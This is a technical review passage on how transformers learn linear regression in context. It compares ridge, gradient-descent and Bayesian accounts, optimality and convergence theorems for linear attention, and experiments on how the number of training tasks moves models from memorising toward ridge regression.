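The table lists each claim's predictions for what happens when an experimenter changes one thing. The predictions for the procedure claim assume that the procedure is gradient descent or Newton's iteration, starting from a weight estimate of zero.

| Change | Output claim | Procedure claim | Posterior claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level in training | The best-fitting ridge penalty follows σ²/τ² | No prediction unless the method specifies a penalty or stopping rule | The represented uncertainty follows the noise level |
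| Number of training tasks, M | The memorising predictor for every finite M, approaching ridge as M grows | The steps never compare the prompt with stored training vectors, whatever M is | With few tasks, a probability for each training vector |
| Condition number of X'X | The fraction λ/(λ + σ²) along every direction | At fixed depth, errors grow along weakly constrained directions, much faster for gradient descent than for Newton | High uncertainty along weakly constrained directions |
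| Depth | No prediction until capacity is sufficient, then no further change | Errors fall from layer to layer at the method's known rate | No prediction |
| Input distribution after training | Ridge if the network learned the general formula, but low training loss does not guarantee this | The same steps with the same constants, so gradient descent diverges once ηλ exceeds 2 | Larger inputs reduce the represented uncertainty |
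| An internal quantity | No prediction | An error added to the weight estimate shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at each remaining gradient step | Altering the represented uncertainty changes the prediction |

The output column assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and the entry for M depends heavily on that assumption. The gradient-descent entries for input distribution and internal changes assume a fixed step size, so a network that adjusts its step size to the prompt could avoid divergence.

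It also matters when the experimenter changes the noise level. Training a new model at each level lets the network learn new step sizes or a new penalty, so a claim about its algorithm that doesn't specify these can fit any result. If the experimenter instead trains the model at one known noise level and adds noise only afterward, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution keeps the old penalty, and a fixed schedule of gradient steps keeps its old shrinkage. Neither account then predicts an adjustment to the new noise, so finding no adjustment would not favor either account.

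### What makes a test discriminating

A test can distinguish two accounts only if they predict different results, and those predictions must be fixed before the result is known. The shrinkage table shows that ridge and seven gradient steps give almost the same answers on prompts whose eigenvalues are all close to 1, so testing thousands of such prompts would not help. The gap is widest near λ = 0.25, where ridge keeps half of the OLS estimate and gradient descent keeps 30%, so prompts with weakly constrained directions make a better test.

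Akyürek and colleagues' noise experiment meets this standard only in part. It compared the correct ridge estimator with OLS and with ridge at other penalties, so the ranking alone does not rule out early-stopped gradient descent. The size of the differences is more informative. With σ² = 0.25 and prior variance 1, the transformer's average squared difference from the correct ridge estimator was 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The seven-step rule in the table would differ from ridge by about 46 × 10⁻⁵, after dividing by the eight dimensions, even if the two disagreed only along a single direction with λ = 4. This is strong evidence against that rule, but not against gradient descent on the ridge loss, which can come as close to the ridge estimator as its depth allows.

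Adjustable constants weaken a test unless the experimenter fixes them first. The match between GD++ and von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer model needed ten fitted numbers. Such a match is more convincing if the same numbers also predict the model's outputs on prompts with quite different eigenvalues.

When two procedures converge to the same prediction, comparing their final outputs cannot distinguish them. The experimenter then has to compare intermediate layers, or alter an activation and check whether later layers respond as the procedure requires. Testing whether a network uses a posterior requires a similar intervention. Ku and colleagues note that, for some kinds of data, the posterior can summarize everything in the past that matters for predicting what comes next. In linear regression with known variances, X'X and X'y determine the posterior, so a sufficiently flexible decoder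 could recover it from a network that merely stores those two summaries. Successful decoding would therefore show only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, the experimenter would have to alter the represented uncertainty and find that the output changes as predicted.

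## Whether training finds the solutions that the constructions describe

The constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, and training could produce quite different ones. For a single layer of linear attention, three papers from 2023 largely settle whether training finds those weights. For more than one layer, the theorems are weaker and most of the evidence is experimental.

### The best single layer

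Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, work out which weights give one linear-attention layer the lowest possible loss. Their prompts hold n noiseless examples. The weight vector w comes from a standard Gaussian, and the inputs come from a Gaussian with covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The loss is the expected squared error at the query, averaged over all such prompts. They prove that a layer reaches the minimum if it predicts with

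ŵ = A X'y/n, where A = ((1 + 1/n)Σ + (tr Σ/n)I)⁻¹

and tr Σ is the sum of the input variances. This is one gradient step from zero with A as the preconditioner. The matrix A belongs to the network's weights, so it's the same for every prompt.

Without noise, X'y/n equals (X'X/n)w. When the prompt is long, X'X/n is close to Σ, so X'y/n is close to Σw. A also approaches Σ⁻¹, so multiplying X'y/n by A approximately recovers w. With few examples, the second term in A matters too, and it shrinks the estimate much as a ridge penalty would. For example, if four of eight directions have variance 1.75, the other four have variance 0.25, and n is 16, then A multiplies by 0.42 in the high-variance directions and 1.31 in the low-variance ones, where Σ⁻¹ would multiply by 0.57 and 4. On average, the estimate keeps 74% of the true weight along the high-variance directions but only 33% along the low-variance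 ones.

Mahankali and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem for noisy answers. They show that, for standard Gaussian inputs, every layer with the lowest loss takes one plain gradient step, which is slightly stronger than showing that some such layer does. If the training answers come from a neural network with random weights instead of a linear function, the best layer, which cannot use the extra structure, still takes one gradient step for linear regression.

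Their proof also connects the two accounts of in-context learning. As in the loss argument for the Bayesian account, training moves the layer's prediction towards the ridge estimate. Ridge regression needs the inverse of X'X + σ²I, which a linear-attention layer can't compute because it can only add up products of its inputs, so the closest it can come is one gradient step.

### Eight dimensions and sixteen examples

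With d = 8 dimensions, n = 16 noiseless examples and inputs with identity covariance, the formula for A reduces to n/(n + d + 1) = 16/25 = 0.64, so the best layer estimates w as 0.64 times X'y/16.

The resulting error follows from two averages. For standard Gaussian inputs, X'X/16 averages to the identity and its square averages to 25/16 times the identity. If the layer multiplies X'y/16 by some number c, its expected error is therefore

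1 − 2c + (25/16)c²

as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero. At c = 1, which looks like the natural choice because the estimate is then right on average, the remaining error is 56%. The minimum is at c = 0.64 and leaves 36%. OLS leaves none, since 16 noiseless examples determine eight weights exactly.

So the layer is optimal for its architecture but far from Bayes-optimal. It shrinks its estimate by a third even though the data contain no noise, because X'X/16 varies from prompt to prompt and a single step with fixed constants cannot correct for that. Adding noise of variance 0.25 lowers the best multiplier only slightly, to 0.634, and raises the remaining error to 36.6%, while ridge regression would leave less than 4%.

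Longer prompts reduce the error only slowly. With n examples per prompt in d dimensions, the remaining error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), so reducing it to 1% in eight dimensions takes 891 examples per prompt.

### Whether gradient-based training reaches the minimum

The loss of even a single linear-attention layer is not convex, so training could in principle stall before reaching the minimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training reaches the minimum under idealised conditions. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over infinitely many noiseless prompts. From a suitable starting point, gradient flow converges to the same preconditioned step that Ahn and colleagues found.

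The proof assumes a particular starting point, in which the product of the projection and value matrices has only one non-zero entry, which passes on the answers. The product of the key and query matrices compares inputs only with inputs, through a random matrix. Both products share a scale, which must be small enough (below about 0.67 in the worked case). Zhang and colleagues prove that all the entries that start at zero stay at zero. This leaves only a number u and a matrix U to train, and the loss reaches its minimum only when their product equals A. They also show that the gradient cannot become small while the loss is still well above its minimum, so training cannot get stuck.

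These starting weights already have the pattern of von Oswald and colleagues' construction, with the unwanted entries set to exactly zero. The theorem thus proves that training finds the right preconditioner once the pattern is in place. The evidence that training also finds the pattern comes from experiments in which von Oswald and colleagues matched the weights of trained layers to their construction.

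The learned constants depend on the length of the training prompts, and they stay fixed if later prompts are longer or shorter. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. In eight dimensions with identity covariance, it yields these fractions of the initial error:

| Examples per training prompt | 16 examples at test | 160 examples at test | Unlimited examples at test |
|---|---|---|---|
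| 16 | 36% | 15% | 13% |
| 160 | 51% | 5% | 0.3% |

With unlimited examples, X'y divided by the number of examples equals w, but the layer trained on 16 examples multiplies this by 0.64, so its error never falls below 13%. The layer trained on 160 examples multiplies it by 0.95, which makes it better suited to long prompts but worse than the other layer on short ones. OLS would have no error anywhere in the table.

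### Why a fixed preconditioner fails when the inputs change

Zhang and colleagues use the same formulas to show that, with long prompts, the trained layer still works when the weight vectors come from a different distribution, the answers are noisy or the queries are unusual. They also show that it fails when the covariance of the inputs changes.

If the new covariance is Σ₂, then on long prompts X'X/n is close to Σ₂ while A is still close to Σ⁻¹, so the estimate is about Σ⁻¹Σ₂w. The two matrices cancel only if Σ₂ = Σ. If all the inputs triple, Σ₂ is 9Σ, and the layer predicts about nine times the true answer. OLS avoids this error because it inverts the prompt's own X'X. A single linear-attention layer can't do that because its output contains only one factor of X'X, inside X'y, so the inverse it needs must already be in its weights.

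Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer also lost accuracy on tripled inputs, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the same kind of failure. But its error was only 0.58, whereas a ninefold overestimate would give an error of at least 64. The deeper model somehow corrects for most of the change in scale.

Varying the covariance during training does not fix this problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow still reaches the lowest loss in that case, and that the resulting layer still predicts poorly. In their example, each input direction gets a new variance λ for every prompt, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. On long prompts, the layer's estimate along a direction is aλ times the true weight, for some constant a. The estimate is correct only if a = 1/λ, but a is fixed and λ changes from prompt to prompt. The training loss is lowest at a = 1/3, so the layer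 is right only where λ is 3, and averaged over prompts it predicts a third of the true answer. A third of the initial error remains however many examples the prompt contains.

Larger networks handle varied covariances better than a single layer does. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional tasks, some with identity covariance and some with random diagonal covariances. The models trained only on identity covariance coped with random covariances of ordinary size but failed when these were multiplied by 4 or 9. Training on random covariances helped, although even those models fell short of OLS at the largest scale. Because the single layer could not make use of varied data as the larger models did, its failure is due to its architecture as well as its training data.

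### Tasks with a non-zero average

In all these results the weight vectors average to zero, so a gradient step from zero starts from the best guess available before any examples. If w instead varies around a nonzero mean β, the Bayes-optimal predictor starts from β and applies ridge regression to the residuals yᵢ − β·xᵢ.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) prove in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* that linear attention alone cannot fully exploit β. They compare it with a block that adds a linear feed-forward network after the attention layer. The block's lowest loss doesn't depend on β, but the lowest loss of attention alone exceeds it by an amount that grows with the squared size of β and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the worked case, the block reduces the loss from 8 to 2.88, or 36% of its initial value. If every entry of w has mean 3 instead of 0, the loss of attention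 alone is at least 2.8 higher than the block's.

The best block predicts with

ŵ = β + A X'(y − Xβ)/n

which is one preconditioned gradient step from β. To compute it, the attention layer passes on a weighted sum of the examples' inputs along with the sum of their answers. The feed-forward network multiplies the input part by β and combines it with the answer part. This turns the answers into residuals and also adds β·x to the prediction for the query. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that every block with the lowest loss computes this function, though different weights can produce it.

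In the formula, the prior mean is the starting point of the gradient step, and the prior covariance enters the preconditioner, together with the input covariance, the noise level and the prompt length. A network can therefore run a learning algorithm whose constants come from a Bayesian prior.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also call this step nearly Bayes-optimal. This is compatible with the 36% example because their theorem ignores constant factors and assumes noise at least comparable in variance to the noiseless answers. With noise of variance 8 in the worked case, the best single step leaves 52% of the initial error and ridge regression leaves a little over 40%. The gap between them is wide when there is little noise, but noise on this scale limits every predictor and so narrows the gap.

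To test whether the feed-forward network matters in larger models, they then trained six-layer GPT-2-style transformers with and without feed-forward networks on noiseless 20-dimensional tasks with 40 examples.

| Mean of each weight | With feed-forward networks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 8.871 |

A predictor that knew the mean and ignored the examples would have a loss of 20 in both rows. The model without feed-forward networks beats that on the shifted tasks, but its loss is almost 700 times that of the full model. The theorem covers only one linear block, so this observation agrees with the theory but does not follow from it.

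*The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler fix, which is to change the zero that the usual layout puts in the query's answer slot. That zero acts as an initial guess, and it is right only if β is zero. The researchers trained single linear-attention layers on ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions. Adding attention heads lowered the loss up to 11 heads and then stopped helping, consistent with their proof that heads beyond d + 1 make no difference. Even then, the layers did worse than one gradient step from β, by a margin that grew roughly in proportion to the squared length of β. When the researchers replaced the zero with a trainable linear guess v·x, a single head matched the gradient step in both loss and predictions.

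However, they are mistaken in one theorem, where they claim that with infinitely many examples and a non-zero β, the loss of linear attention has no stationary point, meaning no weights at which its gradient is zero. With identity covariance and infinitely many examples, X'y/n equals w whatever the mean is. An ordinary gradient step then makes no error, so the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The proof wrongly treats the examples in a prompt as independent, although they share w. The experiments do not depend on this theorem, and they fit the 2024 result well.

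### Several layers

Ahn and colleagues can prove less about deeper networks, and only with restricted weights. In the simplest restricted form, each layer may update the answers but not the inputs, so L layers take L preconditioned gradient steps. The theorems then identify which preconditioners the loss favours.

| Linear-attention layers | What each layer may change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Answers, with symmetric preconditioners | Two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate reach the lowest loss |
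| Any number | Answers | Steps with multiples of Σ⁻¹ as preconditioners come arbitrarily close to a critical point |
| Any number | Answers and inputs | A version of GD++ comes arbitrarily close to a critical point |

The two-layer theorem assumes standard Gaussian inputs and tasks. A critical point is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. It may be the minimum or a saddle, from which the loss still falls in some directions. Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several critical points. The results in the last two rows therefore show where training could end, but not that it ends there or that no better solution exists.

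The results in those two rows also depend on a convenient assumption about the tasks. The inputs have covariance Σ and the weight vectors have covariance Σ⁻¹, so directions in which the inputs vary little get large weights, and all directions contribute equally to the answers. A change of coordinates turns this into the standard Gaussian problem, and preconditioning with Σ⁻¹ has the same effect as that change. With standard Gaussian weight vectors, as in the single-layer theorem, the best preconditioner would have to balance correcting for the input covariance against the uncertainty from short prompts.

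Experiments provide some of the evidence that the proofs lack. Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional tasks whose input variances ranged from 1 down to 0.0625. The loss fell almost to zero. The learned preconditioners approached multiples of Σ⁻¹ and got no closer to multiples of the identity, which rules out plain gradient descent. When the layers could also change the inputs, the preconditioners grew from layer to layer. This makes sense because the earlier layers even out the inputs, so later layers can safely take larger steps.

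However, Ahn and colleagues also imposed the restrictions during training, so their networks could not have learned an update outside the assumed form. The GD++ rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted from less restricted linear transformers is stronger evidence. Theory and experiment thus support the same multi-layer solution for linear attention, although none of these papers proves that training converges to it.

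### Attention that isn't linear

Ahn and colleagues prove one theorem about non-linear attention, for a single layer that applies ReLU to the dot products. For standard Gaussian inputs, and with one row of the key-query matrix fixed at zero, the best weights have the same pattern as in the linear case but a larger multiplier (0.91 instead of 0.64 in the worked example).

The resulting prediction still isn't quite a gradient step. ReLU discards every example whose input has a negative dot product with the query, which is about half of them. The remaining examples differ from query to query, so no single weight vector describes the predictions. The same calculation as before gives 54% of the initial error, compared with 36% for linear attention. Changing the attention function can therefore produce a different and worse estimator even when the weights are similar.

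Softmax attention is harder to analyse, and the theorems above don't cover stacks of softmax layers with feed-forward networks. The evidence about softmax models comes from training them, as von Oswald and colleagues did with a two-headed layer and Fu and colleagues did with a GPT-2-style model. Neither experiment shows that another training run, or another architecture of the same size, would learn the same procedure.

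### Learned closed-form solutions

Hagiwara's experiments with straight lines, from July and November 2026, show how much this can vary. The networks had two layers of linear attention with layer normalisation, two heads and a width of four. For one input variable, the least-squares prediction at a query u has a closed form:

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and answers, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the answers.

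Hagiwara's construction subtracts the averages in the first layer. The second layer then uses layer normalisation to divide C by V, as Akyürek and colleagues' construction does. To do this, it writes V and −V into two of a token's four entries, and a tiny multiple of C(u − x̄) and its negative into the other two.

To see whether training finds this solution, Hagiwara added an l1 penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the absolute size of certain weights and so pushes unneeded ones to zero. The July paper penalised the input and output weights, while the November paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026), penalised only the output weights. In both papers, the normalisation factor correlated above 0.9 with 1/V in only two of ten runs. In the November paper, unlike in the July paper, the most accurate network was one of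 those two, with a correlation of 0.97 and an average squared error of 0.000058.

Hagiwara regressed that last network's output on ten candidate terms and found coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003 for the three terms of the closed form, and nearly zero for the rest. Inside the network, the final token contributed the correct slope but also several terms that are not in the formula. The other tokens contributed the same extra terms with opposite signs, so they cancelled. The network appears to use the division from the construction as part of a more roundabout calculation.

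The evidence suggests that this network avoids iteration, but the task is a weak test of that. Each prompt had 50 standard Gaussian inputs, so V was usually within about 0.2 of 1, and a fixed step size suited nearly every prompt. Four gradient steps, at the best of five step sizes, reach an error of 0.000061, practically the same as the network's. Hagiwara suggests that the network may have learned the closed form because two layers are too few for enough gradient steps, and that larger networks might learn gradient descent instead. The training target also favoured the closed form, because the network was trained on the least-squares predictions, whereas most studies train on the answers that the task generates.

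### How far a construction predicts the learned solution

A construction gives an upper bound on the lowest loss a network of that size can achieve, since the best such network does at least as well as the constructed one. Predicting the learned computation also requires showing that no other computation of that size does equally well or better.

Training one linear-attention layer finds a solution of the form the construction describes, because the layer can express so few functions that only one of them minimizes the loss. The construction had this form before anyone proved it optimal. The constants come from the training distribution, not the construction, and they account for both the 36% error and the failure on new input covariances. When the tasks have a non-zero mean, the form changes too, and the original construction is no longer the best available once the network has a feed-forward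 layer to store that mean.

The prediction is weaker for deeper networks because they can express many more procedures. Fu and colleagues' trained model converged far faster than their Newton construction could at the same depth, so training had found a better procedure than the one written to explain it. In Hagiwara's small networks, runs with the same architecture and kind of data reached low error with quite different normalisation factors. A construction that matches one trained network may therefore not describe another, and researchers need to check the match across several runs for any network deeper than a single linear layer.

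## How the number of training tasks changes the learned predictor

Most of the models discussed so far were trained with a new weight vector in every prompt, so the prior over their training tasks was practically the same as the prior over all tasks. The two priors differ when every prompt uses a vector from a fixed pool. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues used such pools to test whether a transformer learns the predictor that minimises its training loss. With large pools it did not, and much of the later debate is about this result.

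### The pool of tasks and the two reference predictors

Raventós and colleagues drew each pool of M weight vectors from a standard Gaussian in eight dimensions, and used 16 examples per prompt with noise variance 0.25. Their main model had 8 layers, a width of 128 and two attention heads per layer. They trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts, or 128 million prompts in all. This averages 2 million prompts per vector when M is 2⁶ (64), and about 3,900 when M is 2¹⁵ (32,768).

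The model's two baselines are the memorising predictor, which is optimal on the M training vectors, and ridge regression with penalty 0.25, which is optimal on new vectors from the same Gaussian.

By a rough calculation, the training vector closest to a new weight vector of typical length (squared length 8) is usually at a squared distance of about 4 when M is 2⁶, 2 when M is 2¹⁰, and 0.8 when M is 2¹⁵. The memorising predictor can do little better than use nearby training vectors, so its squared error in w on new tasks stays close to these distances. By comparison, ridge's expected squared error in w is about 0.3 after 15 examples.

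On the training tasks, the memorising predictor is more accurate than ridge. Even with 2¹⁵ vectors in the pool, 15 examples typically make the nearest wrong vector less likely than the right one by a factor of around e²⁴. The memorising predictor then recovers w almost exactly, while ridge still has an error of 0.3. A model that behaves like ridge on such a pool therefore has a higher training loss than the memorising predictor would.

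To determine which predictor a model resembled, Raventós and colleagues averaged the squared difference between the model's predictions and each predictor's, then divided by the dimension. They did this separately for prompts built from training vectors and prompts built from new ones.

### From memorising to ridge

With up to about 2⁶ training tasks, the model's loss stayed close to the memorising predictor's. The model was nearly optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its loss moved towards ridge's on both kinds of task. It then did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks and somewhat worse on the training tasks.

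The memorising predictor also approaches ridge as M grows, because a large enough pool fills the space of likely vectors. The result is notable because the transformer approached ridge with far fewer tasks. At 2¹⁵ tasks, it was close to optimal on new vectors, while the memorising predictor was still clearly worse than ridge.

### Where more data changes direction

Raventós and colleagues then raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024 without changing the number of steps, which gave the model two or four times as many prompts for each vector. One would expect more training on the same vectors to push any model towards memorising them.

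For pools of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ training tasks, more data moved the model's predictions away from those of ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. The effect reversed somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, at a point called the task-diversity threshold. Above this threshold, more data moved the predictions closer to ridge on both kinds of task.

So the threshold is the number of training tasks above which extra data moves the model closer to ridge instead of further away. The model begins to generalise with far fewer tasks. When trained on 2¹⁰ tasks, it already beats the memorising predictor on new vectors, although it falls short of ridge and would fall further short with more training.

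If these trends continued indefinitely, models below the threshold would end up memorising the training tasks and models above it would end up matching ridge regression, so the gradual change seen in practice would become a sudden jump. Raventós and colleagues describe this jump, which is extrapolated from the measured reversal, as a phase transition in the limit of unlimited data per task.

Doubling the number of steps to a million, with the batch size back at 256, gave the same threshold. Models trained on batches of 128 prompts for a million steps, 256 for 500,000 and 512 for 250,000 behaved identically at every pool size, so their behavior depended on the number of prompts per task.

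### Whether the models are only undertrained

Raventós and colleagues tested whether a model above the threshold would start memorising if trained for much longer. They used a smaller transformer, with 4 layers and a width of 64, so that they could train it for longer. Its threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks and did not move when they gave it eight times as much data, by doubling the batch size and training for 2 million steps.

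When trained on a small pool of tasks, the small model first moved closer to ridge regression and later moved away from it. For pools of up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the training step at which it came closest grew in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks in the pool. If that trend had continued, a model trained on 2¹² tasks would have started moving away about 1.9 times as late as one trained on 2¹⁰, but its distance from ridge kept falling for all 2 million steps. Models above the threshold also had learning curves and final accuracy much like those of a model trained on a new vector in every prompt.

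This is good evidence against a simple delay that follows the same rule, but a steeper rule would still fit. The learning rate also fell to zero over each run, which makes large late changes less likely. The rule broke down at 2¹⁰ tasks, slightly below the threshold the same model showed when the amount of data varied.

As another control, Raventós and colleagues compared the networks' weights. They trained small models on finite pools of tasks and on unlimited tasks, averaged the weights of one model of each kind, and measured the averaged network's training loss. A loss well above that of the two originals indicates a barrier between them. The barrier was large for pools below about 2¹³ tasks and small above that, so models with large pools had settled in the same basin of the loss as models with unlimited tasks. They were also closer to the unlimited-task models in weight space. All the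 models started from the same weights and saw the same inputs and noise, which makes low barriers easier to find. The barrier also falls at a pool size a little above the small model's threshold, so the two transitions agree only roughly.

### Interpolated tasks and blurred memories

New Gaussian vectors can happen to lie near a training vector. For a more controlled comparison, Raventós and colleagues tested the model on interpolations between pairs of training vectors, αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, with α from 0 to 1. They rescaled each interpolated vector to the average length of the pair, since a plain average of two random vectors would be unusually short. The midpoint is generally far from all the training vectors.

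| Training tasks | Performance halfway between two training vectors |
|---|---|
| 2⁵ | Same as the memorising predictor, worse than ridge |
| 2¹⁰ | Better than the memorising predictor, worse than ridge |
| 2¹⁵ | As good as ridge |

The memorising predictor did poorly at the midpoint in all three cases.

A transformer might also remember its training vectors imprecisely, and a blurred memory would generalise better than a sharp one. To test this idea, Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorising predictor's prior with a small Gaussian of variance s². For each training vector wₘ, this gives the estimate

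(X'X + (σ²/s²)I)⁻¹(X'y + (σ²/s²)wₘ)

which is ridge regression that shrinks towards wₘ instead of zero. The smoothed predictor averages these M estimates, giving more weight to those that explain the prompt well. When s is tiny it becomes the memorising predictor, and when s is very large every estimate approaches OLS.

For each M, s was set to the value that gave the lowest error on new tasks. This favoured the blurred predictor, because the transformer had no access to new tasks. The transformer still did better with 2¹³ or more training tasks. This rules out blurring with the same width around every vector and in every direction, but a less uniform loss of detail remains possible.

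### Dimension, regularisation and model size

The distances between random vectors also explain why memorising scales badly with dimension. Halving the squared distance from a new vector to its nearest training vector takes about 16 times as many tasks in eight dimensions and about 65,000 times as many in 32. If the transformer needed its pool to cover the space, its threshold should rise steeply with dimension.

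Raventós and colleagues found a much slower increase. They trained a larger model, with 12 layers and a width of 256, on tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. The prompts held twice as many examples as dimensions, and the noise increased with dimension to keep its size relative to the answers constant. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed about equally close to ridge in every dimension, while the memorising predictor moved further from ridge as the dimension rose. Three values of the dimension are too few to establish a linear law, but they rule out anything like the growth that covering the space would require.

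Weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero during training. Increasing it over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold. It also made the predictions above the threshold less like those of ridge regression, so a lower threshold doesn't mean a better model.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Extra width or depth raised the small model's threshold, but extra width did not change the main model's. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity matters only up to a point. The main model has about eight times as many weights in its layers as the small model, and its threshold is also about eight times as high. That ratio fits the idea that models stop memorising when they run out of capacity, but the main model's lack of response to extra width counts against this as the full explanation.

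### What "non-Bayesian" means here

The title of the 2023 paper calls this behaviour "non-Bayesian", although ridge regression is itself the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. The term refers to the prior over the M training vectors, which were used to generate the training prompts. Above about 2⁶ tasks, the transformer's outputs depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior. The behaviour that the title calls non-Bayesian is still approximately Bayes-optimal, in its outputs, for the Gaussian from which those vectors were drawn. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions.

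The finding doesn't require a Gaussian prior. Raventós and colleagues again found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks when they drew the entries of the weight vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Above the threshold, more training improved performance on new Laplace vectors. They used a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as a stand-in for the exact optimum. Because they compared only losses, this is weaker evidence about which predictor the model had learned than the direct comparison with ridge.

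### The limits of finite training

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that models above the threshold only become more like ridge. They replicated the shift from memorising to ridge in eight, 12 and 16 dimensions, then looked at the distances from both reference predictors at once. Their relative distance is

½ (1 + (distance to ridge − distance to memorising) / distance between the two)

The relative distance is 0 for a model that matches ridge and 1 for a model that matches the memorising predictor. Suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart, and a model's distance to ridge falls from 4 to 3 while its distance to the memorising predictor falls from 11 to 8. The model has moved closer to ridge, but its relative distance has risen from 0.15 to 0.25.

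Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern with pools of 256 and 512 tasks. The models approached both predictors during training, but the memorising one faster. They infer that every such model would probably move away from ridge if training went on long enough.

Their result shows that ridge isn't the only predictor that models above the threshold approach. It doesn't overturn the reversal that Raventós and colleagues measured, because the distance to ridge still fell. Their runs were also much shorter, with about 13 million prompts instead of at least 128 million, and a model that is still reducing its general errors will tend to approach both predictors. The claim that all models eventually turn is as much an extrapolation as the claim of a phase transition.

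Longer training runs on a simpler problem show why the question is hard to settle. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers to predict draws from urns with different mixtures of balls. They trained for 100,000 steps with up to 2⁷ urns, but to make the models switch to memorising, they trained for 2 million steps with 2⁸ urns and 10 million with 2⁹. The learning-rate schedule also mattered in regression, where gradually lowering the rate moved one model further towards memorising, but not when the warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500.

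*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers some evidence for a real limit on how many tasks a model can memorise, though for Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before it. The time a model took to memorise K training chains grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula, halving the gap between K and 7,000 would quadruple the time, and above 7,000 the model would never memorise the chains. However, the formula was fitted to finite runs, and a steep but finite increase could look similar over the same range.

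### Replications and revisions

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with a two-layer transformer and half the noise variance. Each larger pool included every task in the smaller ones, so they could compare all the models on a task that each had trained on. Fully trained models matched the memorising predictor with up to 128 tasks and ridge regression with 362 or more, while those with 182 or 256 fell in between. In a setting closer to the original, Panwar and colleagues had earlier found that models with up to 2¹¹ tasks lost some of their ability on new tasks late in training, while models with 2¹² or more did not.

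| Experiment | What marks the boundary | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, main model | More data starts to favour ridge | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| Raventós and colleagues, small model | More data starts to favour ridge | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| Panwar and colleagues | Performance on new tasks stops declining late in training | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| Carroll and colleagues | Final model changes from memorising to ridge | 128 to 362 |

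These boundaries differ by a factor of about a hundred, partly because they answer different questions. The change from memorising to ridge has replicated well, but the number of tasks at which it happens has not. Carroll and colleagues did not determine why their models with large task pools never moved away from ridge. The possible reasons they listed include limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to keep learning.

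All of these comparisons rely on point predictions, and different posteriors can give the same point prediction. Aswadi and colleagues therefore trained transformers to output a distribution over the answer, again in eight dimensions with noise variance 0.25. The shift towards ridge appeared both in the mean predictions and in the posteriors they recovered from the models, so it is not an artefact of comparing means.

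*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) provides a theoretical counterpart. In its model, training on ten tasks in ten dimensions makes the loss on new tasks rise over time, while training on 100 tasks makes it fall steadily. As in the transformer experiments, the model needs more tasks in higher dimensions to generalise equally well.

The number of training tasks may be the wrong measure of their diversity, since many tasks can be crowded into a small region of the task space. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) instead varies how much of the space the training tasks cover. It draws them from a cap on a sphere and tests the model on tasks around the opposite pole. Models began to succeed there once the cap reached about 120 degrees from its centre, whatever the dimension.

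Turnbull and Simon most directly challenge the importance of the number of training tasks. They first reproduced the diversity effect without a transformer, using a network with a random, fixed first layer, in which training adjusts only the final layer. In eight dimensions with 15 examples, its performance on new tasks tracked that of the memorising predictor with up to four training tasks, then approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks rose to about 64. In three dimensions, the network generalised almost perfectly from prompts of 96 examples after training on only four tasks, provided the four task vectors had mean zero and equal variance in every direction (which makes them the corners of a regular tetrahedron). It showed no sign of memorising them after a billion training prompts.

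They then trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, adjusted to have mean zero and identity covariance. The pools differed mainly in kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that here measures how far the pool departs from a Gaussian shape. Any random sample of 256 vectors has some kurtosis by chance. All the models first approached ridge. The model trained on an ordinary random pool began to memorise soonest, the one whose pool had 30% of the usual kurtosis began later, and the one whose pool had none stayed close to ridge throughout training.

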